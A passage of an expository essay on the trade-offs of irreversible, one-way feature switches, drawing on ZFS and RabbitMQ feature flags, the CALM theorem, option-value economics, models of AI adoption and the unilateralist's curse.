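Enabling features in a fixed order, with no way back, can make a system far more practical to test by reducing the number of states it can be in. A system with ten independent switches has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. If it must instead enable its ten features in order and can't disable them, it has only 11: none enabled, the first enabled, the first two enabled, and so on.

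This saving comes from the fixed order. If an administrator could also go back down the sequence one step at a time, the system would still have only 11 states, but the number of possible moves between them would rise from 10 to 20.

If the switches are one-way but people can enable them in any order, all 1,024 combinations remain possible. Only the number of moves falls:

| Design | States | Moves between states |
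|---|---|---|
| Ten reversible switches, any order | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| Ten one-way switches, any order | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Fixed sequence, reversible | 11 | 20 |
| Fixed sequence, one-way | 11 | 10 |

Ten reversible switches have 1,024 states, each with ten possible moves, one for each switch. Making the switches one-way halves the total number of moves, because each pair of neighbouring states is then connected in only one direction.

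The developers of ZFS gave up a fixed sequence when they replaced its 28 numbered versions with named features. According to the ZFS manual, administrators can enable most of these features independently. Twenty-eight fully independent features would allow about 268 million combinations. Dependencies between features, rather than the ban on disabling them, reduce that number. Encryption requires `bookmark_v2`, which requires `bookmarks`, which requires `extensible_dataset`, so these four features have only five possible combinations of enabled and disabled instead of 16.

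Supporting only one direction still saves work. If ten features each convert data, making them reversible means writing ten more conversions for the opposite direction and keeping them working, even though people may rarely use them. Saving this work is probably part of why designers remove the way back, but RabbitMQ's developers mention the work of maintaining old behaviour only when they explain why flags eventually become mandatory.

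Designers can also argue, more ambitiously, that a system whose permissions only grow is easier to prove safe. Computer scientists have studied this question since the 1970s. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a model in which a table lists the rights each user or program has over each object, such as a file, and commands can change the table. The "safety" problem is to determine whether somebody could ever acquire a particular right to a particular object. An algorithm can solve this problem in restricted cases, but no algorithm can solve it for every system in the model.

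*Monotonic Protection Systems* (Harrison and Ruzzo, 1978) examines systems with no commands that take away rights or destroy objects. Even for these systems, no general algorithm exists, including when each command checks at most two conditions before it acts. The problem becomes solvable if each command checks only one. Removing every way back is therefore not enough to make a system easy to analyse. These systems can create new users and objects without limit, so there is no final list of states to check. By contrast, ten switches have at most 1,024 states, and a computer can check them all quickly whether or not the switches are reversible.

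It can also be hard to tell whether a system is monotonic, meaning that nothing in it is ever taken back. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found an error in the 1976 paper's proof about systems whose commands each make only one change. The proof relied on the false assumption that such systems are monotonic for the purpose of safety analysis.

In a fixed set of switches, some may require others to be on. If none requires another to be off, an analyst can find every capability that anyone could ever enable by starting with everything off and turning on whatever the rules allow until nothing more can be turned on. For ten switches, this takes at most ten steps, instead of a search through 1,024 states. The method also works if the switches are reversible, because turning one off never makes another available.

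Irreversibility affects what is allowed only if a rule requires something to be off. Imagine an office where employees can install unsigned drivers only while "developer mode" is on and can reach the payroll database only while it is off. With a reversible switch, an employee could turn on developer mode, install a malicious driver, turn developer mode off and then open the payroll database. A one-way switch prevents this, because a computer that has been in developer mode can never reach the database again. A reversible switch that left a permanent mark would also prevent it, if the database refused any marked computer. Samsung Pay works roughly this way, and the phone's owner can still remove the unapproved software.

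### Agreement between machines

When several machines share one setting, messages between them may arrive late, twice or in the wrong order. A one-way switch handles this simply. Each machine stores 0 for "off" or 1 for "on". When it receives another machine's value, it combines the two with logical OR, which gives 1 if either value is 1. No message can therefore change a stored 1 back to 0.

Suppose an administrator enables a capability on machine A. A's message reaches B quickly, but the message to C is delayed. Meanwhile, C sends B its old value, 0. The table compares merging by OR with a simpler rule in which the latest message overwrites the stored value. The three digits are the values of A, B and C.

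| Event | Merging by OR | Latest message overwrites |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| The administrator enables the capability on A | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B receives 1 from A | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| B receives the old 0 from C | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| C receives the delayed 1 from A | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |

With the overwriting rule, B ends up off while A and C are on. With OR, all three end up on regardless of order, because *x* OR *y* equals *y* OR *x*, grouping makes no difference, and repeating a value changes nothing. The "on" value only has to reach every machine eventually, directly or through another one. Until then, the machines can disagree.

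Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019) explain the general principle behind this in *Keeping CALM*. A program *P* is monotonic if additional input can only add to its output, so if *S* ⊆ *T*, then *P*(*S*) ⊆ *P*(*T*). The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") states that a program can reach consistent results across machines without coordination (machines waiting for one another) if and only if it is monotonic. Ameloot and colleagues proved the theorem formally, and *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) states its two directions as separate theorems.

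Two of Hellerstein and Alvaro's examples show the difference. In a deadlock, two tasks each wait for the other. Once two machines have found a deadlock, no message from a third can make it disappear, so they can report it immediately. Garbage collection, by contrast, removes from memory any object that nothing refers to any more. A machine that knows of no reference to an object still has to check with all the others before deleting it, because one of them may have a reference.

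A one-way switch has the same asymmetry. Once C receives a 1, somebody must have enabled the capability, but if C still has a 0, somebody may have enabled it already. The check suggested under integrity would allow disabling once no data needs the feature, but it has the same problem if the data is spread over many machines.

A few seconds of waiting for coordination would hardly matter for a switch that an administrator may change twice a year. Such delays matter more in systems that handle a constant stream of requests. Hellerstein and Alvaro cite research in which advanced data stores spent up to 90% of their time waiting for coordination, and a design without it ran more than a hundred times faster. RabbitMQ already makes every node confirm that it supports a flag before enabling it, so its developers can't be relying on coordination-free switches.

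The machines can even agree on "off" without coordination. One common technique records a deletion by leaving the deleted item in place and adding a permanent marker, called a tombstone. A switch could work similarly, using 0 for "never enabled", 1 for "on" and 2 for "switched off for good". Each machine would replace its number only with a higher one. If A has 2, B has 1 and C has 0, all three end up at 2, whatever order the messages arrive in.

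The numbers can also continue past 2, with odd numbers for "on" and even numbers for "off", so that people can use the switch any number of times. This creates a problem if two administrators act at the same time. Suppose all machines are at 1. One administrator switches the capability off on A, which brings A to 2. Another administrator, unaware of this, uses C to switch it off and then on again, which brings C to 3. All the machines will settle on 3, and the capability comes back on against the first administrator's wishes. A designer who considers that dangerous can stop the numbers at 2, so that once anyone switches the capability off, it stays off.

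The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer settings that change in only one direction, but the final state doesn't have to be "on". A lock that can only remove a permission merges just as easily.

Any action that depends on the capability being off everywhere does need care. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a similar problem with an online shopping cart. The servers can record added and deleted items in any order and still agree on the contents, but if the checkout request arrives before some of these changes, those changes are lost. To prevent this, the servers can either coordinate at checkout or wait until they have processed every change on a list that the customer's browser sends with the request. An administrator who switches a capability off to install older software on all the machines would likewise have to make sure the change had reached every one of them.

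*Weak Forms of Monotonicity and Coordination-Freeness* (2012) showed that some reasoning that appears to need coordination can do without it if individual machines can determine that a fact doesn't exist. For example, if only machine A can enable a capability, A can check its own memory to confirm that the capability hasn't been enabled.

Merging by OR is simpler than any of these schemes, but it also makes errors permanent. If a faulty script stores a 1 on a single machine, every other machine will eventually store it too, and no later message can correct it.

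## When does losing the way back cost more than it protects?

If someone permanently enables a capability and then learns that it is harmful, it is too late to act on that knowledge. When the stray 1 spreads to every machine, for example, nobody can correct the mistake even though everybody can see it. In the 1970s economists worked out how to measure what people lose when they give up the chance to act on later knowledge, and their method also shows that this loss is sometimes worth accepting.

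### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions to develop land that nobody could restore afterwards. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forest. If the government waits a year, it can still build the road, but once it builds, it can't bring the forest back. People may learn during that year how much the forest matters to them, and the government can act on this only if it has waited.

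Planners often simplify by replacing every uncertain amount with its average and choosing the option with the highest total. Henry showed that this leads them to take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk. The average leaves out their ability to wait and decide differently depending on what they learn.

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. Some economists call it "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

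### A worked example

Suppose an administrator can enable a capability this year or next year. If the capability is sound, it yields 10 in each year of use. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case it still yields 10 this year but causes a loss of 60 next year. The truth comes out at the end of this year whether or not anyone has used the capability, perhaps because outside researchers are examining it. Ignoring discounting, the administrator's options are worth the following on average:

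- **Enable now, with no way back:** 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 6
- **Wait, and enable next year only if the capability is sound:** 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8
- **Enable now, with an off switch for next year:** 10 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 18

One-way enabling passes a simple cost-benefit test because its value is 6, compared with 0 for never enabling. It is still the wrong choice if the administrator can wait.

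An administrator who forgot about the coming news would undervalue waiting. On today's odds, enabling next year is worth 8 − 12 = −4, so waiting looks the same as never enabling, which is worth 0. The news raises the value of waiting from 0 to 8, and this increase is the option value. A planner can subtract it from the value of the irreversible step, which gives 6 − 8 = −2. Because this is below 0, the planner should wait.

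The net advantage of waiting is only 2, because the administrator gives up the 6 from enabling now. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, traced a disagreement among economists to a confusion between option value and net advantage. The net advantage can be negative even though the option value never is, so an irreversible step may be right even when waiting would bring useful information.

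Whether it is better to enable the capability now or wait depends on the chance of harm, *p*. One-way enabling is worth 20 − 70*p* and waiting is worth 10 − 10*p*. If *p* is below 1/6 (about 17%), the administrator should enable the capability now, because waiting would give up a year's benefit to avoid a small danger. If *p* is above 2/7 (about 29%), one-way enabling fails even the simple test. Between these values, one-way enabling passes the simple test, but the administrator should still wait.

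Waiting can also mean losing more than one year's benefit. The forum post *adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* points out that an opportunity may be gone by the time people feel ready to take it. In the example, if there were a 30% chance that the capability would no longer be available next year, waiting would be worth only 5.6, and one-way enabling would again be the better choice.

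The off switch is better than waiting by 10 at any value of *p*, because the administrator collects the first year's benefit and still avoids the loss. Leaving it out to save work therefore makes sense only if the work saved is worth more than 10. But the example favors off switches because the harm comes late. If a capability leaks confidential files on its first day, switching it off the next year doesn't help much.

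### When only use reveals the harm

Now suppose that nobody can find out whether the capability is harmful until somebody has used it for a year.

| Choice | Truth emerges without use | Truth emerges only through use |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 | 0 |
| Enable now, one-way | 6 | 6 |
| Enable now, with an off switch | 18 | 18 |

An administrator who waits knows no more next year than this year. Enabling next year is still worth −4, so the best choice at that point is never to enable, and waiting is worth 0. One-way enabling is still worth 6, so it is now better than waiting. Irreversibility therefore justifies waiting only if the administrator can also learn more without using the capability.

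Fisher and Hanemann call the two situations "independent" and "dependent" learning. Their example of dependent learning is an oil field off the California coast, where a company has to drill to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. For independent learning, they use biologists' research on the medicinal properties of wild plants, which doesn't require clearing a forest. They thought independent learning was often the more realistic assumption for environmental decisions.

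Developers can find some software faults by reading the code or running a test cluster. Others appear only after an unusual sequence of events that hardly ever happens outside real installations.

Even if learning requires use, a small trial may be enough. Suppose the administrator enables the capability permanently on a tenth of the machines, and this always reveals whether it will produce a gain or a loss. The trial yields 1 in the first year. In the second year, the administrator either enables the capability everywhere, for a gain of 10, or is stuck with a tenth of the loss, which is 6. The expected total is 1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 7.8, compared with 6 for enabling it everywhere immediately.

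The trial is worth much less if it usually misses the problem. Suppose a harmful capability has only a 10% chance of showing its fault on those machines. A year without trouble then lowers the estimated chance of harm from 20% to about 18%. This is still too high to enable the capability on the other machines, and the trial is worth only 0.6. Fisher and Hanemann also concluded that the right policy depends on how much a little development reveals, which is a question of fact. Such a trial also requires a switch that can enable the capability on only some machines. Active Directory's Recycle Bin can only be enabled for a whole forest.

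### Two economic models with different advice

Economists have built similar models of how quickly society should adopt AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) recommends slow adoption, while *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) finds that faster adoption is often better. Their conclusions differ mostly because they make different assumptions about learning and reversal.

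Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses, and the damage is greater if the technology is more powerful. After a disaster, some sectors can return to the old technology, but others are stuck with the new one. They suggest, for example, that schools may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm students' learning.

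In this model, people learn by watching time pass. Let μ be the probability that a disaster will ever happen, and λ the rate at which it arrives if it is going to. As long as nothing bad happens, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ), however many sectors use the technology. If η is the probability that a sector can't switch back, the sector should adopt the new technology when:

gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck with it

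The loss is what the sector could have produced from then on with the old technology, minus what it produces with the new one, net of damage. The least dangerous sectors should adopt first, and the others should follow as μ falls.

In an illustrative calculation, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of disaster, arriving after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back to the old one, with damages of one to five times their output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years, and by their formula even the safest sector should wait about 18 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years, partly because the possible damage also grows faster. They warn that these parameters are highly uncertain.

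These long delays depend on η. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and so would the right-hand side of the condition. Each sector should then adopt as soon as the new technology outperforms the old one, which in this illustration happens almost immediately.

In the model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman calculate a tax that would correct this. The tax is also proportional to η, so a firm that could always switch back would owe nothing. Another remedy is to let only the less dangerous sectors adopt at first and make the others wait until a disaster has become unlikely enough.

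Gans changes how people learn. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible adoption that takes place in the first. Full adoption is certain to reveal a harm, and no adoption reveals nothing. If the technology yields a benefit *b* per period, causes damage *d* with probability μ, and can be withdrawn after the first period, full adoption is worth the following (again ignoring discounting):

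*b* − μ*d* + (1 − μ)*b*

If a technology has a benefit of 10 and possible damage of 40, a planner using only present information would reject it when the chance of damage is above 25%. At 30%, the first period loses 2 on average, but the planner then withdraws the technology if it is harmful and otherwise keeps it, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Trying it is therefore worth 5, and it stays worthwhile up to a 40% chance of damage.

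Gans also works out the other combinations. In this table, an optimist is a planner who would adopt the technology based on current information, and a pessimist is one who wouldn't. The entries show how the chance to learn changes adoption in the first period.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower for an optimist; may be faster for a pessimist |
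| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

If adoption is irreversible and people learn about the technology by using it, an optimist holds back part of the adoption so they can decide on the rest after learning more. A pessimist may adopt a little to find out more.

Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions belong in the bottom right of the table, where Gans gives an optimist the same advice. The remaining question is how people in fact discover harms. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans thinks laboratory testing works well for products such as drugs, but may miss harms that depend on how people change their behaviour, such as students losing motivation. Neither model measures how people have discovered harms in the past, so choosing between them means judging which is more plausible.

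There is more agreement about small trials. Acemoglu and Lensman name experiments in a few sectors as a topic for future work, and Gans's Project Syndicate commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) consider tests before general release, which provide information without full adoption.

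*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that can increase its use of a technology but never reduce it. The firm learns both from use and from the passage of time. Some side effects become visible only after enough of both, so neither a long pause nor a short, large trial would reveal them.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how much the firm can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or how far its interests differ from society's. Under somewhat narrower conditions, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. For a one-way switch, this would mean enabling the capability on a few machines at a time and checking the results from each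 group before deciding on the next.

### A permanent feature that turned out to be faulty

Problems with ZFS's `hole_birth` feature emerged after it could no longer be switched off. The feature records when each hole (a block of zeroes) appeared, so that ZFS doesn't have to resend old ones.

In some cases ZFS wrongly recorded this time as 0, in effect making the hole as old as the file. According to OpenZFS's *FAQ Hole birth*, the sending command then treated the hole as already sent and skipped it. The receiving machine therefore never created the hole.

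This could happen if someone deleted a file and then created another with the same internal number and with gaps in it. According to a notice carried by Openwall (2016), the copy of the new file could then contain data from the deleted one where there should have been zeroes. ZFS reported no error, so someone using the copy as a backup might not have noticed until they needed it. Launchpad's *ZFS "partially filled holes lose birth time"* records a separate fault with a similar result, which occurred when someone wrote data into part of a gap.

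The developers' workaround was a setting called `send_holes_without_birth_time`, on by default, which makes ZFS send every hole whose recorded time is 0. The FreeBSD change recorded in *svn commit* added little more than the setting and one condition in the sending code. Debian's *dmu_traverse.c*, from a much later version of ZFS, still has the setting on by default.

The workaround makes ZFS resend some holes that the other machine already has, which wastes time but does no damage. It doesn't change the fact that once the feature is enabled, software that doesn't support `hole_birth` can't open the pool, even just to read it.

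An off switch might not have been a better remedy. The 2016 notice named two earlier changes to ZFS as likely causes. One affected only pools with `hole_birth` enabled, but the other made matters worse in pools where it was disabled, so switching the feature off might have replaced one fault with another.

### Block cloning: switching off the wrong suspect

In 2023 ZFS developers used a similar setting before they knew what was wrong. ZFS had gained a feature called block cloning, which copies a file by referring to its existing blocks instead of duplicating them. In April, after the feature reached FreeBSD's development version, Dawidek (2023), in *git*, listed several problems. One was a fault in block cloning that affected compressed blocks of about 60 to 112 bytes. These were "embedded" blocks, which the permanent `embedded_data` feature stores inside pointers, so the fault arose from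 the interaction of two features. Another problem also corrupted data but was unrelated to block cloning.

An administrator who had been avoiding block cloning found it enabled after he ran `zpool upgrade`. He asked in the mailing-list thread *current status of zfs block_cloning on CURRENT?* whether this alone could corrupt his data. He couldn't disable the feature, but Dawidek had added a setting that controlled whether ZFS used it. According to another message in the thread, pools where cloning was already active seemed to need special handling so that they could clean themselves up. The forum post *dont enable block cloning just yet* notes that FreeBSD 14.0 came with cloning switched off.

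OpenZFS 2.2.0 came with block cloning switched on, and in November users reported that parts of copied files had turned into zeroes. People quickly linked the corruption to block cloning, which already had a reputation for losing data (Norris, 2024, *Dirty deals*). The developers released version 2.2.1 with cloning off by default (Larabel, 2023, *OpenZFS 2.2.1 Released Due To A Block Cloning Bug Causing Data Corruption*). Users could turn it on again with the `zfs_bclone_enabled` setting (DebugPoint News).

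But Phoronix's *OpenZFS Is Still Battling A Data Corruption Issue* reported the following week that version 2.2.1 could still corrupt data, and so could versions older than 2.2, which didn't have block cloning. Despair Labs' *A data corruption bug in OpenZFS?* (2023) traces the root cause to the way ZFS detects holes, the empty stretches of a file that read as zeroes. A program copying a file can look up where its holes are and skip them. To report them correctly, ZFS has to check new data that is still in memory as well as what is on the disk. If ZFS misses the new data, the program can skip that data as if it were a hole and leave zeroes in the copy.

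Switching cloning off may still have helped. infoomatic (2023) warned in *OpenZFS 2.2 -> 2.2.1 Block Cloning Bug Data Corruption* that this seemed only to make the bug much harder to trigger. That offers some protection while developers look for the cause, but can also give users a false sense of safety.

The mistaken diagnosis did little lasting harm because the setting was reversible. Users temporarily lost a way to save disk space. According to support.tools, a technical website that still blames block cloning for the corruption, the feature stayed off by default for most of two years. If the developers had used a restricting lock, they would have permanently removed a useful feature because of a fault elsewhere.

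### What a use control can and cannot do

Both ZFS settings are use controls, which leave the feature enabled but stop ZFS from relying on it. A designer with a good reason to make the permission permanent, such as data that needs the feature, can still add a use control, which can recover much of the value of an off switch.

In the worked example, suppose a use control prevents a share *s* of the harm in the second year. One-way enabling is then worth:

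10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 × (1 − *s*) = 6 + 12*s*

If the control prevents all the harm, the result is 18, the same as with an off switch. If it prevents more than a sixth of the harm, enabling now is better than waiting. An imperfect control can therefore be worth having, although the threshold depends on the numbers in the example.

A use control has to act at the point where the harm arises. The fault in `hole_birth` caused damage when ZFS sent data to another machine, so the developers could prevent the damage at that step. The control also has to be ready before anyone needs it, or the developers have to be able to release an update quickly. Like any reversible setting, it offers little protection against an intruder with administrator privileges.

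The more serious limit is that a use control can't repair what the capability has already done. The developers' change to the sending command didn't fix the backups that were already faulty, and nothing in those backups showed that they were faulty. An administrator would have had to compare each copy with the original or send all the data again, and neither was possible if the original was gone.

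Existing data can also keep the risky code in use. ZFS lets administrators choose how each dataset calculates checksums, the short codes that reveal damaged data, and one of the methods is Skein. An administrator who loses confidence in Skein can choose another method for new data, but the old data still has Skein checksums. According to Debian's copy of the ZFS manual, the Skein feature stays active until the administrator has destroyed every file system that ever used it. A setting that only stopped ZFS from writing new Skein checksums would not protect the pool from a fault in the code that reads existing ones.

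People can also come to depend on a capability, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's example of language models in schools. The off switch may still work, but using it would cause so much disruption that nobody wants to.

When the harm comes entirely from what already exists, *s* is zero and one-way enabling is worth 6 again. An off switch would do no better, because using it would come too late to prevent the harm. The administrator has to limit the damage beforehand, for example by keeping the original data until someone has checked the copies, or by starting with a few machines whose data the organisation can do without.

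## What goes wrong when many people or installations share the decision?

The administrator in the worked example decided alone, bore the whole gain or loss, and managed one installation. In practice, twenty administrators may have the same authority, the people who use the machines may have none, and a script may enable a capability on installations that no administrator has looked at. Each of these situations adds a separate risk when nobody can switch the capability off again.

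### When any one of twenty people can decide

Suppose 20 administrators can each enable a harmful capability for a whole organisation. Each assesses it independently and has a 95% chance of recognising the harm and leaving the capability off. The chance that all 20 leave it off is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one enables it is about 64%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the general problem. When each member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic member decides for all. In one of their examples, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two for hunting in 1859. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

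The curse doesn't depend on selfishness or on a general bias towards action. In the model, everyone wants what is best for the group, and people underestimate the value of the step as often as they overestimate it. If *p* is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful step for a good one, and *N* people can take it, the chance that somebody does is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* at 5%, the risk grows quickly:

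| Switch holders | Chance that at least one enables the harmful capability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

The value of *p* depends partly on how harmful the step is. Bostrom and colleagues draw the errors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A step whose true value is −1 then looks good to about 16% of people, and if 20 people can take it, there is a 97% chance that somebody will. For a step whose true value is −3, those figures fall to about one person in 740 and a 3% chance. The curse is therefore mostly a problem with moderately harmful capabilities, which a competent administrator could easily misjudge. If nobody can switch such a capability off, the harm adds up over the years.

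The curse is milder with a reversible switch. Bostrom and colleagues expect people to waste effort undoing mistakes, or one side to keep reversing what the other has done. If the switch is one-way, the 19 administrators who disagree can't turn the capability off again. The administrators' judgements then combine as the machines' values did under merging by OR, where a single 1 makes the result 1 however many 0s there are.

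The number of decisions also grows over time, because a refusal lasts only until the next person considers the question. If an organisation has two administrators and replaces both every year, 20 people will have had control of the switch after ten years. If each of them considered enabling the harmful capability once, the chance that somebody enabled it is again 64%.

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) also uses the formula, but with *N* as the number of actions by AI systems, any of which might contribute to an irreversible loss. If each action independently has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 actions will. Shu and Wei conclude that AI systems should have no authority over decisions that are very hard to reverse. They also present a theorem that people keep control under such limits, but this follows almost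 directly from the assumption that people must authorise every such decision. Limiting the authority of AI systems also doesn't solve the problem of the 20 administrators, since they are all people.

### Should the optimist hold back?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. One way is to require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. Sensible bidders at an auction similarly bid less than they think the prize is worth, because they know the winner is often the person who overestimated it the most.

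The more people who could act, the higher the estimated value each should require before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this threshold for a case where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. Someone who decides alone should act whenever the estimate is above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and to 1 with four. The calculation assumes that everyone knows how many others there are and follows the same rule, which real administrators are unlikely to do.

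An administrator can roughly infer what colleagues decided from the switch itself. If a one-way switch is still off after several years, every colleague who considered turning it on must have decided against it. This is only weak evidence, though, if most colleagues never opened the settings page.

A simpler rule is to give the decision to one member of the group. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately arbitrary choice, the tallest person. The others can keep their own opinions but don't act on them. The risk in the example then falls from 64% to 5%, whoever is chosen. An organisation can do the same by withdrawing the permission from 19 of its 20 administrators, which would cause almost no inconvenience because the step is taken only once. The result then depends on the remaining administrator's judgement.

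Conformity would also have stopped some people who turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues accept that it is far from clear whether universal conformity would have made history go better. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this as a concession that the historical record doesn't support them. Bostrom and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the record. People may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and past societies may have suppressed independent action so strongly that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it.

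On this view, the answer depends on what else holds people back. A company that requires three signatures and a month's notice for every change may already enable the capability too rarely. If any of 20 administrators can enable it with one click and no approval, nothing offsets the unilateralist's curse.

### Judgements that go wrong together

The figure of 64% assumes that the administrators' errors are independent. In practice they read the same release notes and forum threads, and often ask the same consultant, so they share some of their judgements, which weakens the curse. If all 20 adopt one person's judgement, the risk is 5%, the same as for one person. If they form four groups of five, and each group follows a different adviser, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

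They don't make mistakes any rarer on average, however. This becomes clear if each of the 20 administrators instead runs a separate installation, and each decision affects only that one:

| | Independent judgements | One shared judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of installations enabled by mistake | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one mistake | 64% | 5% |
| Chance that all 20 are mistaken | Practically zero | 5% |

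With independent judgements, the 64% is much less alarming here than it was for a shared switch. Typically one or two administrators make a mistake and have to rebuild their own installations, while the other installations keep running. The most optimistic administrator no longer decides for everyone, so the unilateralist's curse doesn't arise. A shared judgement is the greater worry, because it can put all 20 installations in trouble on the same day and leave no sound one to fall back on.

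The unilateralist's curse matters only when one person's act affects everyone, as when someone enables the Active Directory Recycle Bin for a whole forest. If a designer narrows the scope of such a switch, an overly optimistic colleague's decision to enable it affects fewer people, even if nobody's judgement improves.

### People who live with the decision but don't make it

An administrator can also make a bad decision for a group without misjudging anything. The capability in the worked example yields 10 in each year of use but has a 20% chance of causing a loss of 60 in the second year. Suppose it runs on an office computer with six users. The administrator gets the whole benefit, but all six share the loss equally, at 10 each.

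| Choice | Value to the administrator | Value to all six together |
|---|---|---|
| Enable now, one-way | 10 + 8 − 0.2 × 10 = 16 | 10 + 8 − 0.2 × 60 = 6 |
| Wait a year for more information | 8 | 8 |
| Enable now, with an off switch | 18 | 18 |

The group would be better off waiting, but the administrator gains by enabling the capability at once. On these numbers, waiting is better for the group once the chance of harm exceeds a sixth, while the administrator prefers one-way enabling at any chance below 100%. More information wouldn't help, because the administrator already knows the odds.

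With an off switch, the two sides agree, because the administrator also wants to avoid the loss and will switch the capability off in time. If the administrator bore none of the loss, the other five could only hope that the administrator would switch it off for their sake.

The Windows setting for AI agents is off by default, but when one administrator turns it on, it is on for every user of the computer, including the other administrators. An administrator can also turn it off again, so it is an example of one person deciding for everyone but not of one-way enablement.

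The setting lets Windows create separate accounts for agents and a workspace where they can use applications while a person works on something else. It doesn't contain an AI model. At first, turning it on also let agents read and change files in six folders of a user's profile, and the way to limit this was to turn the whole setting off. A user who objected therefore had to persuade an administrator to turn agents off for everybody.

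Later preview builds (26100.7344 onwards) ask for consent for each agent, so a user can refuse an agent access to these folders without disabling agents for anyone else. This comes closer to Microsoft's stated goal of having users approve every request for their data. Consent would be even more valuable if the main setting were permanent, because access to these folders would be the only thing an unwilling user could still refuse.

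Consent to file access doesn't cover everything an agent does that can affect other people. By default, an agent can use any application available to all users of the computer. Microsoft also lists a known fault that keeps the computer from going to sleep while an agent's conversation is active. Someone who tries to shut it down during that time may see a warning that another person is still using it. These are small nuisances, but they can affect colleagues who never started an agent.

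Enabling a capability can also affect things people created earlier. Rancher, a program for managing Kubernetes clusters, has a feature flag for hashing tokens, the secret codes that people and programs use to prove who they are. Hashing replaces the stored code with a scrambled value from which nobody can practically recover the original. According to Rancher's *Feature Flags*, enabling the flag hashes all existing tokens as well as new ones, and nobody can disable the flag afterwards. The people who already had tokens have no say. They probably benefit, since a thief who copies the database gets only the scrambled values, so a decision made without people's consent doesn't always harm them.

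### Installations that nobody decides about

In the cases so far, somebody considered the capability before enabling it. In many installations, a program enables one-way features automatically, without anyone making that decision. For example, RabbitMQ confirms that the RabbitMQ Cluster Kubernetes Operator, a management tool, enables every available flag when a cluster starts.

The Operator's developers are more cautious about other settings. Upgrading the Operator doesn't give existing clusters new defaults or a newer version of RabbitMQ, because the developers don't want an upgrade to change what a customer has specified. An administrator could usually reverse a changed default, but the flags the Operator enables at the start are permanent.

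Other tools do the same at different moments:

- **Kolla Ansible**, which installs the cloud software OpenStack, enables all stable RabbitMQ flags during deployments, reconfigurations and upgrades, according to a release note by Crees (2024). An administrator who only means to change a setting can therefore trigger a permanent step.
- **RabbitMQ for Tanzu Application Service**, a packaged edition, enables all flags when an administrator runs the task that upgrades every instance. Broadcom warns that skipping this task also means that the upgrade or patch won't reach the instances.
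- **CloudAMQP**, a company that hosts RabbitMQ for its customers, enables all stable flags after an upgrade on every cluster it runs, as CloudAMQP explains. In effect, the company is the switch holder for all of them.

Ezmeral, a data platform from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), follows the same pattern as RabbitMQ. Administrators can choose whether to enable new features after a manual upgrade, but a fresh installation enables them automatically, according to HPE's *Step 4*. HPE's *cluster feature enable* says that nobody can disable a feature once it is enabled. HPE also tells administrators to upgrade every client that accesses the cluster before they enable anything new, so the decision also affects the people who run those clients.

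#### Copies that inherit the decision

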